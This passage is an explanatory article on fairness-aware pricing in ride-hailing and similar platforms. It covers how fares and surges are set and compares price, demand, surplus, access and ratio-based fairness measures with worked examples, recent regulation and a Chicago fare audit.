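# Fairness-aware pricing on platforms: equitable access and its cost in revenue

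## How platforms set prices by place

Fairness-aware pricing uses algorithms to set prices under a rule that limits how much prices, or access to a service, may differ between groups of customers or between places. Most of the evidence on it comes from ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft, because they price each trip separately and every trip has an address at each end. Airlines, lenders, grocery-delivery services and vehicle-sharing schemes vary their prices in similar ways. Economists and regulators mainly want to know what a fairness rule costs and who pays for it. The answer depends heavily on why an algorithm would charge two neighbourhoods differently.

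### What goes into a fare

A ride-hailing platform starts with a base fare, usually a fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre and a rate per minute. When ride requests in an area exceed the available drivers, the platform multiplies the base fare by a surge multiplier. A $10 trip at a multiplier of 1.8 costs $18. Some operators add surge as a separate charge instead. *Important Notice on Temporary Surge Pricing Cap*, from Xpress, a ride-hailing operator in the Philippines, lists a flag-down fare, a distance charge, a time charge and a surge charge. From 20 December 2025 to 4 January 2026, a temporary rule capped the surge charge at the sum of the distance and time charges. A trip with a flag-down fare of 40 pesos and 160 pesos for distance and time could cost at most 360 pesos.

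Many apps don't show passengers these parts. They quote a single upfront price, based on the trip's predicted length and duration, which the passenger accepts before the car arrives. People who compare upfront prices from different neighbourhoods cannot tell whether a difference comes from distance, traffic or a local surge.

Surge pricing discourages some ride requests and is also supposed to bring out more drivers. According to SunStar's *LTFRB issues temporary cut in TNVS surge pricing*, the Philippine transport regulator said surge was originally meant to improve service by getting drivers online when and where demand is high. But platforms decide separately how much extra the passenger pays and how much extra the driver receives. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes the maps on which Uber and Lyft show drivers where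 they can earn more. Lyft recalculates its offers every two minutes. In the paper's model, the bonus is a flat sum attached to a zone, regardless of the length of the trip that follows.

Revenue is everything passengers pay. The platform's cut is the part of the fare it keeps after paying the driver, and profit is what remains of that cut after the platform's other costs, such as insurance and payment processing. These amounts don't always change together. GMA News reported that during the temporary Philippine cap, platforms could take no commission on the surge part of a fare, so a surge raised revenue but did not raise the platform's cut.

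### Why the best price differs from one district to the next

A customer's valuation is the most they would pay for one ride. A district's market share is the fraction of its potential customers whose valuation is at least the price. Price elasticity is the percentage change in rides, and therefore in market share, for a one per cent change in price.

Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, work with the simplest version of such a market. A seller faces two groups of customers, which may differ by income, by phone operating system or by location. At price *p* the number of buyers in group *g* is *a* + *bp*, where *a* is the size of the group's market and *b*, a negative number, is its sensitivity to price. If each unit costs the seller *c*, profit from the group is (*p* − *c*)(*a* + *bp*), and the price that maximises it is

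*p*\* = −*a*/(2*b*) + *c*/2.

−*a*/*b* is the highest valuation in the group, the price at which the last buyer stops buying. So the best price is halfway between the seller's cost and that valuation.

In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 1,000 people who might want a trip of the same length. The most each person would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $40 in the richer district and from $0 to $20 in the poorer one. Each ride costs the platform $8, mostly in driver pay, and there are always enough cars.

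| At the profit-maximising price | Richer district | Poorer district |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $24 | $14 |
| Market share | 40% | 30% |
| Price elasticity | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Revenue | $9,600 | $4,200 |
| Profit | $6,400 | $1,800 |
| Consumer surplus | $3,200 | $900 |

Consumer surplus is valuation minus price, added up over the people who buy. A passenger who would have paid $30 and pays $24 has a surplus of $6. Social welfare is the seller's profit plus consumer surplus, here $12,300 for the two districts together. Driver pay counts only as a cost under this definition, so welfare excludes whatever drivers earn beyond the minimum that would persuade them to work. This exclusion matters when a pricing rule shifts money between drivers and passengers.

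The algorithm can arrive at these prices without data on anyone's income, as long as it can detect that passengers in one district are less sensitive to price. If both districts paid $16, a 1 per cent price increase would lose the platform about 0.7 per cent of its rides in the richer district and 4 per cent in the poorer one. The platform therefore earns more by raising the price in the richer district and cutting it in the poorer one. The poorer district still ends up with a lower market share, despite its lower price, because the $8 cost is a larger part of what its residents can spend.

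The result also depends on what the platform maximises. If it maximised revenue and ignored the $8 cost per ride, it would charge $20 and $10 and sell to half of each district. Revenue would rise from $13,800 to $15,000, and profit would fall from $8,200 to $7,000. A platform that keeps a fixed percentage of every fare and leaves the cost of driving to the driver has an incentive close to maximising revenue. If it pays drivers a separately calculated amount, its incentive is closer to maximising profit, as in the table. A reported loss of "revenue" from a fairness rule can therefore be larger or smaller than the loss in what the company is trying to maximise.

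### Drivers and destinations

Costs also differ by place. In the formula above, the platform adds half of any extra cost to the price, so rides will be more expensive in a district that costs more to serve, even if its residents value them the same as everyone else does.

One such cost is the drive to the pick-up point, which Philippine rules make a separate charge. For a small hatchback, the charge is up to 24 pesos when the driver is within one kilometre, 72 pesos at three kilometres and 120 at five, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer. A passenger in a neighbourhood where few drivers wait therefore pays more for the same journey, although no one has decided to charge that neighbourhood more. India includes the cost in the base fare, which under the 2025 national guidelines covers at least three kilometres to pay for driving without a passenger, according to Outlook Business' *Govt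 Allows Cab Aggregators to Charge Up to 2-Times of Base Fare*.

The destination matters for a similar reason. After a trip to a quiet suburb, the driver may wait a long time for another passenger or drive back empty, which is less likely after a trip to the city centre. If the driver loses $6 in earnings as a result, and the platform has to make up the loss, the formula adds $3 to the fare. Two trips of equal length from the same street can therefore have different prices. Xu and colleagues account for this in their model by adjusting the value of each match between a driver and a passenger for the conditions the driver will face afterwards.

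A local shortage of drivers is another reason to vary prices, and it can make itself worse. When few drivers are idle, the platform sends them to distant passengers, and the long pick-ups leave even fewer idle. Xu and colleagues, who summarise earlier work on these "wild goose chase" failures, treat bonuses for drivers as a remedy. In their simulations on New York City data, their method of setting bonuses by zone raised net operating profit by 2.4 to 8.4 per cent over the best competing method. They advise platforms to offer bonuses in a shortage only if the extra drivers would produce matches worth more than all the bonuses, including those that go to drivers who would have taken a passenger anyway. Two zones with the same shortage can therefore warrant different bonuses. A district of short, cheap trips is likely to get a smaller bonus or none, and it may stay short of cars while a district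 with more lucrative trips does not.

### Price gaps and access gaps

Availability is the probability that a vehicle is free when a customer willing to pay asks for one. Access is the fraction of potential customers who get a ride, which is market share multiplied by availability. The example above assumed that cars were always free. Suppose instead that drivers can cover only 150 rides in the poorer district. At $14, 300 people there want a ride and half of them find a car. Availability is 50 per cent and access is 15 per cent, against 40 per cent in the richer district, where cars are still plentiful. Residents of the richer district can complain that they pay $10 more for the same trip, but in the poorer district half of those who want a ride at the lower price can't get one.

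Changing the price does little for them as long as the number of cars stays fixed:

| Price in the poorer district | Market share | Availability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| $14 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| $17 | 15% | 100% | 15% |

At each of these prices, 150 people ride, but who they are and how much money they have left depend on the price. If the platform assigns cars at random among the people who request one, consumer surplus falls from $750 at $10 to $225 at $17. Social welfare rises from $1,050 to $1,575, because only the people with the highest valuations still request a car at $17. Whether that is an improvement is open to dispute, since a high valuation may reflect wealth as easily as urgent need. The economic case for surge pricing is that if drivers receive the higher price, more of them will come, and access can rise along with the fare.

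Equal prices do not guarantee equal access either. At $16 in both districts of the example, 60 per cent of the richer district and 20 per cent of the poorer one would be willing to ride, before accounting for whether a car is available. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this effect in a congested service that charges everyone the same price. People wait in a virtual queue and drop out at a rate that rises with the price, faster in some classes of user than in others. The operator cannot see which class a person belongs to and treats everyone alike, but price-sensitive users still leave in larger numbers. Earlier work by members of the same group found that a surge price that only ever rises with demand can drive such users out without relieving the congestion.

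A rule against price gaps and a rule against access gaps would require different things of a platform, and the two may conflict. Elmachtoub and colleagues call equal or nearly equal prices "price fairness" and equal or nearly equal market shares "demand fairness." Access fairness also covers availability, so it requires information about the fleet as well as about customers.

### Who could impose a rule

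A platform could adopt a fairness rule itself by adding a limit to its pricing software. It has the data for any of these rules, including records of requests that ended without a ride. But it may hesitate because a competitor without such a rule can still charge the most profitable price in each district. A city or state can impose a rule on all competitors at once, but it can usually observe prices and completed trips more easily than failed requests, so a cap or an equal-price rule is easier to enforce than a standard for access.

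Recent legislation has focused on a related practice, surveillance pricing, in which a company uses a shopper's personal data to set an individual price. Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that Uber and Lyft are among the companies that have come under scrutiny for it, though many of the companies deny doing it. Pricing by place needs no personal profile, and most of the new rules permit a platform to charge the same high fare to everyone who sets out from a particular street.

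Some governments restrict personalized pricing or cap fares, but none of the measures described here obliges a platform to charge two neighbourhoods the same price or to serve them equally well. Since 10 November 2025, New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required a seller whose algorithm sets a price with a customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" (Singer, Chun and colleagues, *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*, 2025). The statute, reproduced in the New York State Assembly's bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), exempts location data that a ride-hailing vehicle uses solely to calculate a fare from mileage and trip duration, and a court may impose up to $1,000 for each violation. The bill, known as the One Fair Price Act, would replace disclosure with a ban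 and raise the maximum penalty to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. It would also exempt location data that a customer knowingly shares and a company uses to assess local supply and demand, which leaves room for surge pricing by area. The legislature passed the act in June 2026, and the governor has until 31 December to act on it (Wilson Sonsini, *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing*, 2026). New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a similar ban on 12 November 2026 and sent it to the mayor (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). Other governments limit fares directly. India's 2025 guidelines let platforms charge at most twice the base fare at peak hours, up from 1.5 times, and at least half the base fare at other times (Deccan Chronicle, *New Cab Aggregator Rules Allow Fares Up to 2x During Peak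 Hours*). In the Philippines, a 2019 circular caps surge at twice the base fare (SunStar).

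## Measures of fairness for prices and access

A platform can obey a surge cap or a ban on personalized pricing and still treat two neighbourhoods very differently. A rule to prevent this would have to specify whether to equalize fares, waiting times, the share of people who ride or the benefit they get from riding. Researchers have written formulas for all of these. A price change that narrows one gap often widens another, so the choice of measure can determine which neighbourhood a rule helps.

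### Four gaps between two neighbourhoods

*Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) considers a seller that can charge each of two groups its own price. The seller knows how valuations vary within each group and has enough supply for everyone willing to buy. The paper proposes four measures of fairness, each the absolute difference between the groups in one quantity. *V* is a customer's valuation, *p* is the price, and the subscripts 1 and 2 denote the groups.

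- Price fairness: |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.
- Demand fairness: |*q*₁ − *q*₂|, where *q* = P(*V* ≥ *p*) is the group's market share.
- Surplus fairness: |*S*₁ − *S*₂|, where *S* = E[max(*V* − *p*, 0)] is consumer surplus averaged over the whole group, with non-buyers counting as zero.
- No-purchase valuation fairness: |*N*₁ − *N*₂|, where *N* = E[*V* | *V* < *p*] is the average valuation of the people who do not buy.

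Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of residents, each of whom might take one ride. Valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $10 in the poorer neighbourhood and between $0 and $20 in the richer one. A ride costs the platform $4 to supply. This is the earlier example of two districts with every dollar amount halved. The most profitable price in each neighbourhood is again halfway between the cost, *c*, and the highest valuation, *b*, and the market share at price *p* is 1 − *p*/*b*.

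| At the most profitable prices | Poorer neighbourhood | Richer neighbourhood | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $7 | $12 | $5 |
| Market share | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Consumer surplus per resident | $0.45 | $1.60 | $1.15 |
| Average valuation of non-buyers | $3.50 | $6.00 | $2.50 |

Revenue per resident is $2.10 in the poorer neighbourhood and $4.80 in the richer one. Profit per resident is $0.90 and $3.20, and social welfare per resident is $1.35 and $4.80.

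The richer neighbourhood pays more, but a larger share of its residents ride and they gain more from riding. Which neighbourhood the platform disadvantages therefore depends on which measure in the table one uses.

As before, the gap in market share comes from the cost of supply. At a cost of zero, the best prices would be $5 and $10 and both market shares would be 0.50, but the price gap would still be $5. In general, the two best prices differ by (*b*₂ − *b*₁)/2 whatever the cost, while the market share at the best price is 1/2 − *c*/(2*b*). An auditor who compared only fares would therefore find the same disparity at a cost of $4 as at a cost of zero, while one who compared ridership would find a disparity only at $4.

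### How much of the gap to remove

Few proposals insist on complete equality. Cohen and colleagues use a fairness level, α, between 0 and 1. If *M* is the quantity compared and a star marks the unconstrained best prices, the rule is

|*M*₁(*p*₁) − *M*₂(*p*₂)| ≤ (1 − α) |*M*₁(*p*₁\*) − *M*₂(*p*₂\*)|.

The seller then chooses the most profitable prices that satisfy the rule. At α = 0 the rule changes nothing, and at α = 1 the two quantities must be equal. In the example, α = 0.4 would allow a price gap of at most $3 under price fairness, or a gap in market share of at most 0.06 under demand fairness. The same α can therefore restrict the seller slightly under one measure and severely under another.

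The formula limits the gap between prices without setting the prices themselves. Fares of $7 and $10 satisfy a limit of $3, and so do fares of $9 and $12. The platform will pick whichever pair earns it the most.

A regulator would also have trouble measuring the right-hand side, which depends on the prices the platform would have charged without the rule. Nobody observes those prices once the rule is in force, so a platform could exaggerate its unconstrained gap to keep a larger actual gap. A fixed limit in dollars or percentage points would avoid this problem, but it would not adjust when costs or demand changed.

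### For and against each gap

Price fairness is the easiest of the four to check, since it requires only fares for comparable trips. It also resembles existing law. US housing rules forbid lenders to set different mortgage rates or fees by race, religion or sex, and New York State banned gender-based price differences in 2020. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has discussed "relative price caps", which limit the difference between what a firm charges new and long-standing customers. But in the example, equal prices would probably remove the poorer neighbourhood's lower fare. At a common fare of $8, residents of the richer neighbourhood would pay $4 less per ride, while those of the poorer one would pay $1 more and a third of its riders would stop riding.

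Demand fairness suits services that everyone should be able to get. Cohen and colleagues cite a college that wants students from every income level to have an equal chance of enrolling, and drug companies that charge less in poorer countries. However, a platform can score better on this measure by serving fewer people. In the fare example, raising the richer neighbourhood's fare from $12 to $14 would close the gap without adding any rides in the poorer one. A low market share may also have a harmless cause, such as a good bus route.

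Surplus fairness accounts for both how many people ride and how much they gain. Two neighbourhoods could have equal market shares while riders in one get a bargain and riders in the other barely find the trip worth the fare. Consumer surplus is economists' standard measure of customers' well-being, but it is measured in dollars, and people with more money can offer more dollars for the same benefit. A wealthy resident who would pay $20 to avoid a short walk adds more to average surplus than a poor resident who would pay at most $8 to reach a hospital. Some of the $1.15 gap in the example may therefore come from a difference in income that no fare could remove.

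The non-buyer measure covers people whom the other measures leave out or count as zeros. Cohen and colleagues note that the Financial Conduct Authority considers the severity of harm as well as the number of people harmed, and they treat a non-buyer's valuation as the size of the loss. In this sense, a person who would have paid $11 for a $12 ride has lost more than one who would have paid $1. The measure averages these valuations, so it doesn't reflect how many non-buyers there are, and it also has the problem of measuring need in dollars. In the example, the average is higher in the richer neighbourhood, so by this measure that neighbourhood's non-buyers are treated worse.

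With uniform valuations, this measure adds nothing to price fairness as long as both neighbourhoods have some riders. Non-buyers' valuations are then spread evenly from zero up to the price, so their average is half the price. The gap between these averages and the limit on that gap are both half of those for prices, so the two rules allow the same prices at every fairness level. The rules differ if a price exceeds the valuation of everyone in a neighbourhood. At a common fare of $12, nobody in the poorer neighbourhood rides and the average valuation there is $5, compared with $6 among non-buyers in the richer one. The price gap is zero, but the non-buyer gap is $1. A platform could therefore satisfy price fairness at that fare while serving nobody in the poorer neighbourhood, but the non-buyer rule would still bind.

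### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the platform keeps the poorer neighbourhood's fare at $7 and changes only the fare in the richer one, where it now charges $12. Each measure requires a different move:

| Quantity to equalise | Fare needed in the richer neighbourhood | Market share there | Surplus per resident there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $7.00 | 0.65 | $4.23 |
| Average valuation of non-buyers | $7.00 | 0.65 | $4.23 |
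| Market share | $14.00 | 0.30 | $0.90 |
| Consumer surplus | $15.76 | 0.21 | $0.45 |

Price fairness requires a lower fare in the richer neighbourhood, while demand and surplus fairness require a higher one. Elmachtoub and colleagues note the same conflict, which arises because the group that pays more also buys more. Price fairness therefore lowers that group's price, while demand fairness raises it.

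Cohen and colleagues prove that if the average valuations of two groups differ, no pair of prices can equalise all four quantities. The proof divides the average valuation into parts. Non-buyers make up a fraction 1 − *q* of the group and have an average valuation of *N*. A buyer's valuation is the price plus that buyer's surplus. Therefore

E[*V*] = (1 − *q*)*N* + *qp* + *S*.

In the poorer neighbourhood this gives 0.7 × $3.50 + 0.3 × $7 + $0.45 = $5, which is the average of a uniform distribution from $0 to $10. In the richer neighbourhood it gives 0.6 × $6 + 0.4 × $12 + $1.60 = $10. If *p*, *q*, *S* and *N* were the same in both places, the average valuations would have to be the same too.

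For common types of demand, even two of the four equalities usually cannot hold together. If each group's valuations are spread uniformly between zero and an upper limit that differs between groups, only price fairness and non-buyer fairness can hold together at positive prices with some buyers in each group. If valuations follow exponential distributions with averages that differ between groups, so that low values are common and high ones increasingly rare, no two of the four can hold together at positive prices.

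Fairness measures can conflict even when groups have the same average valuation. Cohen and colleagues compare a group whose valuations are uniform between 0 and 2 with one whose valuations are exponential, both with an average of 1. A common price of 1.594 gives both groups a market share of about 20 per cent. Equal prices and equal market shares are the only two measures that can hold together at positive prices in this example.

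These results concern perfect equality, and a platform can still reduce several gaps at once. In the running example, cutting both fares, to $5 and $9, reduces the price gap from $5 to $4 and the gap in market share from 0.10 to 0.05, but it also lowers the platform's profit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a company or regulator should choose one measure to suit the setting. A regulator willing to accept partial fairness could still combine modest limits on prices and market shares.

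### When there are not enough cars

All the calculations so far assume a car for everyone willing to pay. In *Fair Fares for Vehicle Sharing Systems*, Elmachtoub and Kim (2026) drop that assumption for shared bicycles, scooters and cars. With Π for availability, access at a location is *q*Π, and access fairness at level α requires

|*q*₁Π₁ − *q*₂Π₂| ≤ (1 − α) |*q*₁\*Π₁\* − *q*₂\*Π₂\*|.

Measuring access as market share multiplied by availability can reverse a ranking based on market share alone. If a poorer neighbourhood has a market share of 0.30 and availability of 90 per cent, and a richer one has a market share of 0.40 and availability of 60 per cent, access is 0.27 in the poorer neighbourhood and 0.24 in the richer one.

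Availability at each location also depends on the price at the other. Customers take vehicles from one location and leave them elsewhere, so a fare cut in one neighbourhood can increase or reduce the number of vehicles available in another. The platform therefore cannot calculate access separately for each neighbourhood, as it can with market share.

Access fairness comes closest to what residents experience, because someone who accepts the fare but finds no car is as unable to make the trip as someone who cannot afford it. But a platform can satisfy it by serving fewer people in the better-served area, and in Elmachtoub and Kim's model of two locations, imposing it always reduces consumer surplus at both. Measuring access also requires an estimate of how many people might want a ride. A platform that counts only the people who open its app will overstate access in the places it serves worst,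 because it misses residents who have stopped looking for a car after never finding one.

Even customers who get a car may wait longer for it when cars are scarce. If a minute of waiting is valued at 30 cents, a $7 ride after a 10-minute wait costs the passenger $10 in all, and a $12 ride after a 3-minute wait costs $12.90. The fares differ by $5, but the full costs differ by only $2.90. This comparison depends on the value chosen for a minute. Economists often infer the value of time from earnings, which would count a poor resident's ten minutes as a smaller loss than a rich resident's.

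Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *HCRide*, a paper on assigning drivers to passengers, measure fairness in waiting time directly. Average waits in their ride-hailing data from Shenzhen differ considerably among 491 regions, and also between rush hour and midday within a region. Their definition has two parts. Passengers in the same region and the same hour should wait equally long. Between regions, the expected wait *W* should be proportional to the number of passengers per driver:

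*W*₁/*C*₁ = *W*₂/*C*₂, where *C* = β × (passengers ÷ drivers).

The factor β is an adjustable weight. If β is the same everywhere, a region with four passengers per driver may have waits twice as long as a region with two.

Jiang and colleagues object that requiring equal waits everywhere ignores differences in supply and demand. Sending cars across a city to equalise waits could indeed keep many of them driving empty. But their alternative counts the drivers who prefer to work in a region, so a neighbourhood that drivers avoid gets a longer "fair" wait. A regulator worried about neglected neighbourhoods could hardly accept this as the standard, though it may be useful for dividing a day's fixed supply of drivers.

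### Protecting the worst-off

A platform can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Rules that protect whoever is worst off avoid this. Economists call them Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. Elmachtoub and colleagues write the price version as a ceiling and the demand version as a floor:

*p* ≤ (1 − α)*p*ₕᵢ + α*p*ₗₒ and *q* ≥ (1 − α)*q*ₗₒ + α*q*ₕᵢ in every group.

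The rule-maker chooses the high and low limits, and α sets a point between them. With price limits of $12 and $7, an α of 0.4 produces a ceiling of $10. With market-share limits of 0.30 and 0.40, an α of 0.5 produces a floor of 0.35. In the example, the platform would have to lower the poorer neighbourhood's fare to $6.50 to reach that floor, and raising the richer neighbourhood's fare would not help it comply.

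Governments already use price ceilings for essential goods. Elmachtoub and colleagues mention caps on what US patients pay for insulin and limits on rent increases. In ride-hailing, though, a price ceiling and a floor on market share can help different people. A $10 ceiling would save riders in the richer neighbourhood $2 a ride but leave the poorer neighbourhood's $7 fare unchanged. The floor would benefit the poorer neighbourhood, but the platform might leave if it were set too high. A market share of 0.65 there would require a fare of $3.50, which is less than the cost of the ride. A rule-maker would then have to require service or pay for it.

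### When each customer sees a different price

So far each neighbourhood has had a single fare. In practice fares differ from trip to trip, and sometimes from customer to customer. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, define several kinds of equality for such prices:

- Price parity: the whole distribution of prices is the same in both groups. The same fraction of each group sees a price below $10, for example, and the same fraction sees one above $20.
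- Marginal price parity: the average price is the same in both groups.
- Conditional price parity: two people who differ only in their group see the same price.
- Take-up-conditional parity: the distribution of prices is the same among the buyers in each group, and also among the non-buyers.

Equal average prices can hide differences in how much prices vary. One neighbourhood might always pay $12 while another pays $8 half the time and $16 the other half. Average prices can also differ when conditional parity holds, meaning that everyone pays the same price under the same conditions. Suppose everyone pays $10 normally and $16 during a surge. If half the trips from one neighbourhood happen during surges, because many residents finish work late at night, its average fare is $13. If only a fifth of another neighbourhood's trips happen during surges, its average fare is $11.20.

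A defender of conditional parity would say that the platform treated both neighbourhoods alike because they faced the same surge, while a defender of marginal parity would object that rich and poor people work different hours, so the surge falls more heavily on one group. They disagree mainly about which characteristics may justify a price difference. A company can charge groups different prices without using group membership to set them. Kallus and Zhou recall that the office-supply chain Staples once set prices according to how close competitors' shops were, which led to higher prices for rural customers. The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, set prices by postal code, and Asian customers faced higher prices as a result.

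Hiding group membership from a pricing algorithm does not guarantee equal average prices across groups. Kallus and Zhou show that a seller can equalise the averages without using group data, but earns less than a seller allowed to use it. A legal ban on using group data can therefore make a rule on average prices more expensive to follow.

Two groups can also be offered the same average price but pay different average prices. *Doubly Fair Dynamic Pricing* (Xu, Qiao and Wang, 2022) calls equal average offers "procedural" fairness and equal average accepted prices "substantive" fairness. Suppose the platform quotes every resident of the two neighbourhoods either $4 or $8, with equal probability. The average offer is $6 in both. In the poorer neighbourhood, 60 per cent accept $4 and 20 per cent accept $8, so the average accepted price is $5. In the richer one, 80 per cent accept $4 and 60 per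 cent accept $8, so the average accepted price is $5.71.

A single fixed price for everyone satisfies both conditions. Xu, Qiao and Wang prove that a seller must randomise its prices to earn more than the best single price while still satisfying both. It would have to draw prices for each group from a different lottery, chosen so that both averages match between the groups. That may be fair to the groups on average, but two neighbours who request the same trip at the same moment could get different quotes by chance, and many passengers would call that arbitrary.

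Kallus and Zhou place these definitions in a wider taxonomy. It includes total access, which is the fraction of all customers who buy, and access parity, which requires the same fraction in each group. With enough cars for everyone, access parity is the same as demand fairness. Another measure is the difference between the price a company sets from its estimate of demand and the price it would set if it knew demand exactly. For example, an algorithm trained on little data from one neighbourhood may overcharge customers there. They show that knowing whether predicted demand is too high or too low is not enough to tell whether the price is too high or too low, because the price also depends on the estimated response to price changes.

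Another measure, concordance, is the probability that, of two customers, the one who sees the higher price also values the good more. It shows how well prices direct a good to the people who value it most, and groups can be compared by how often errors in this sorting disadvantage them. The last measure is the good's later effect, such as better health after a vaccination.

They match these aims to types of market. For ordinary consumer goods, they favour equal average prices. For loans and insurance, whose prices partly reflect the risk of default or a claim, they favour equal prices for people with the same characteristics. For vaccines, bed nets and other goods with wide public benefits, they favour neither, because lower prices for people who would otherwise go without can increase access. They consider access relevant in all these markets.

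Ride-hailing fits two of these categories. A ride home from a restaurant is an ordinary consumer good, but a ride to a clinic from a place without buses is closer to a public service. Saxena, Zhang and Shahabi (2023), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Ride-Hailing Pricing for Equitable Policy Making*, cite an analysis which found that 20 to 40 per cent of Uber trips in six large US and European cities had no viable public transport alternative. For those trips, the case for an access measure is stronger than the case for equal fares.

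Kallus and Zhou also criticise measures that rely on valuations. A company observes only whether a customer bought at the price offered. It can be certain which of two customers has the higher valuation only if the one offered the lower price refuses and the one offered the higher price accepts. They also doubt that a low willingness to pay shows a low need. Poor households may spend little on preventive healthcare because they have little money, although they might benefit from it more than others. This objection applies to the surplus and non-buyer measures of Cohen and colleagues, both of which need valuations. A regulator can check prices and purchases without knowing valuations.

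### Ratios of rides

Saxena and colleagues compare rides with a ratio instead of a difference. Their model is a US test for discrimination in hiring, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) calls the "four-fifths rule" and which researchers generalise as the p%-rule. If an employer selects applicants from one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Relative Rideability, or R2, applies the idea to trips:

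R2 = min(*d*₁, …, *d*ₘ) / max(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ).

Each *d* is the average number of trips by residents of a disadvantaged group, and each *e* is the average for a group that is not disadvantaged. A higher score is better. In the running example the score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which would fail a four-fifths test. If a ride cost nothing to supply, the score would be 1. If everyone paid the same $8 fare, the score would be much worse, at 0.20/0.60 = 0.33.

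The ratio is simple to calculate and explain, and it needs no information about valuations. But it does not reflect scale. Market shares of 3 and 4 per cent give the same 0.75 as shares of 30 and 40 per cent, although the first difference affects a tenth as many people. Because the ratio compares the lowest group with the highest, it can only stay the same or fall as a city adds groups. Residents who own cars may also take few rides by choice, so equal numbers of trips are not obviously the right goal.

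The legal model has also lost support within the US government. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the employment guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The employment commission has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The rule never applied to ride-hailing fares, so a city can still use the ratio as a statistic, but it has less reason to treat 80 per cent as an established legal threshold.

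### Whose trips, and which areas

Every measure here requires a list of areas and a decision about who belongs to them. Saxena and colleagues use the "economically disconnected areas" defined by Chicago's regional planning agency, which are census tracts with concentrations of low-income households and of either minority residents or people with limited English. About a third of the city's population lives in these areas.

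R2 refers to trips by residents of these areas, but Chicago's public records do not identify riders, so the score instead counts any trip that begins or ends in a disconnected area. It includes a wealthy visitor's ride to a restaurant there but leaves out a local resident's ride from a job in the city centre to the airport. A rise in the score might therefore come from visitors rather than residents.

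The researchers also compare consumer surplus between the two kinds of area to measure how affordable rides are. The records lack both the surge multiplier and the fares that people saw and declined, so the researchers infer surges statistically from unusual trips. They use those estimates to calculate price elasticity and then surplus. Errors in the inferred surges carry through to the surplus estimates, so the surplus comparison is weaker evidence than a count of trips.

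Fairness is better measured per resident than per trip if the concern is whether people can get around, because each person then counts once however often they travel. An average over completed trips counts a daily passenger hundreds of times a year and omits people who have stopped riding because of high fares, so it can make an expensive neighbourhood look cheaper than it is. However, per-trip measures are easier to produce because platforms and cities already record trips, and they may suit questions about fares better than questions about access.

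Elmachtoub and Kim's published code calculates price and access fairness both by trip, which has an origin and a destination, and by origin alone. A comparison by origin shows whether people leaving two neighbourhoods face similar conditions overall. It can miss a high fare on one important route, such as the one to the hospital, if other routes are cheap. Comparing individual routes would reveal that fare, but it divides the data into many small groups. With only ten requests on a route, the difference between market shares of 0.30 and 0.40 is one passenger.

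Redrawing boundaries can create or remove a gap without any change in fares. Suppose a city redraws the map in the example so that each new area contains half of the poorer neighbourhood and half of the richer one. The average fare quoted is now $9.50 in both areas, and both have a market share of 0.35. The areas are perfectly equal on every measure based on area averages, although the same people pay $7 and $12 as before. Large areas are more likely to hide gaps in this way, and very small ones produce gaps by chance. A regulator could guard against both problems by fixing the boundaries before looking at the prices and by checking whether the result holds with a different map.

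## What audits of prices in use have found

Public records of ride-hailing trips contain fares, but not what passengers were willing to pay or which quotes they refused, so audits based on these records compare the fares that passengers paid. Such audits can show that two neighbourhoods pay different amounts, but rarely why. They also cannot measure how much revenue a fairness rule would cost, because the platforms audited do not follow one.

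### Fares per mile in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips and fares, and the city publishes the data. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) analysed about 68 million of the 100.7 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019, leaving out shared rides and incomplete records. The city rounds fares to the nearest $2.50 and gives each trip's start and end only by census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people. It does not identify passengers, so the audit compares neighbourhoods rather than individual riders.

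For each of 1,159 tracts, the researchers averaged the fare per mile. They then took one trait at a time, such as the percentage of residents who are not white, and split the tracts at a threshold. The size of the gap is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average fare below the threshold − average fare above it) ÷ standard deviation of fares.

They repeated this at every threshold and combined the results with a random-effects model, which gives more weight to more precise estimates. They then compared each combined figure with those from 1,000 random groupings of tracts to test whether it could be due to chance.

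The table reverses the sign of the original figures, so a positive number means higher values where the trait is more common. An asterisk marks a p-value above 0.05.

| Trait of the neighbourhood | Ride-hailing fare per mile, pick-ups | Ride-hailing fare per mile, drop-offs | Ride-hailing time per mile, drop-offs | Taxi fare per mile, drop-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white residents | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.31 | −0.07* |
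| Residents below the poverty line | +0.19 | +0.28 | +0.25 | −0.05* |
| Residents over 40 | −0.66 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −0.52 |
| High-school education or less | −0.24 | −0.15* | −0.08* | −0.41 |
| Homes below the median price | −0.23 | −0.19* | −0.17* | −0.32 |
| Non-US citizens | +0.10* | +0.07* | +0.11* | −0.04* |

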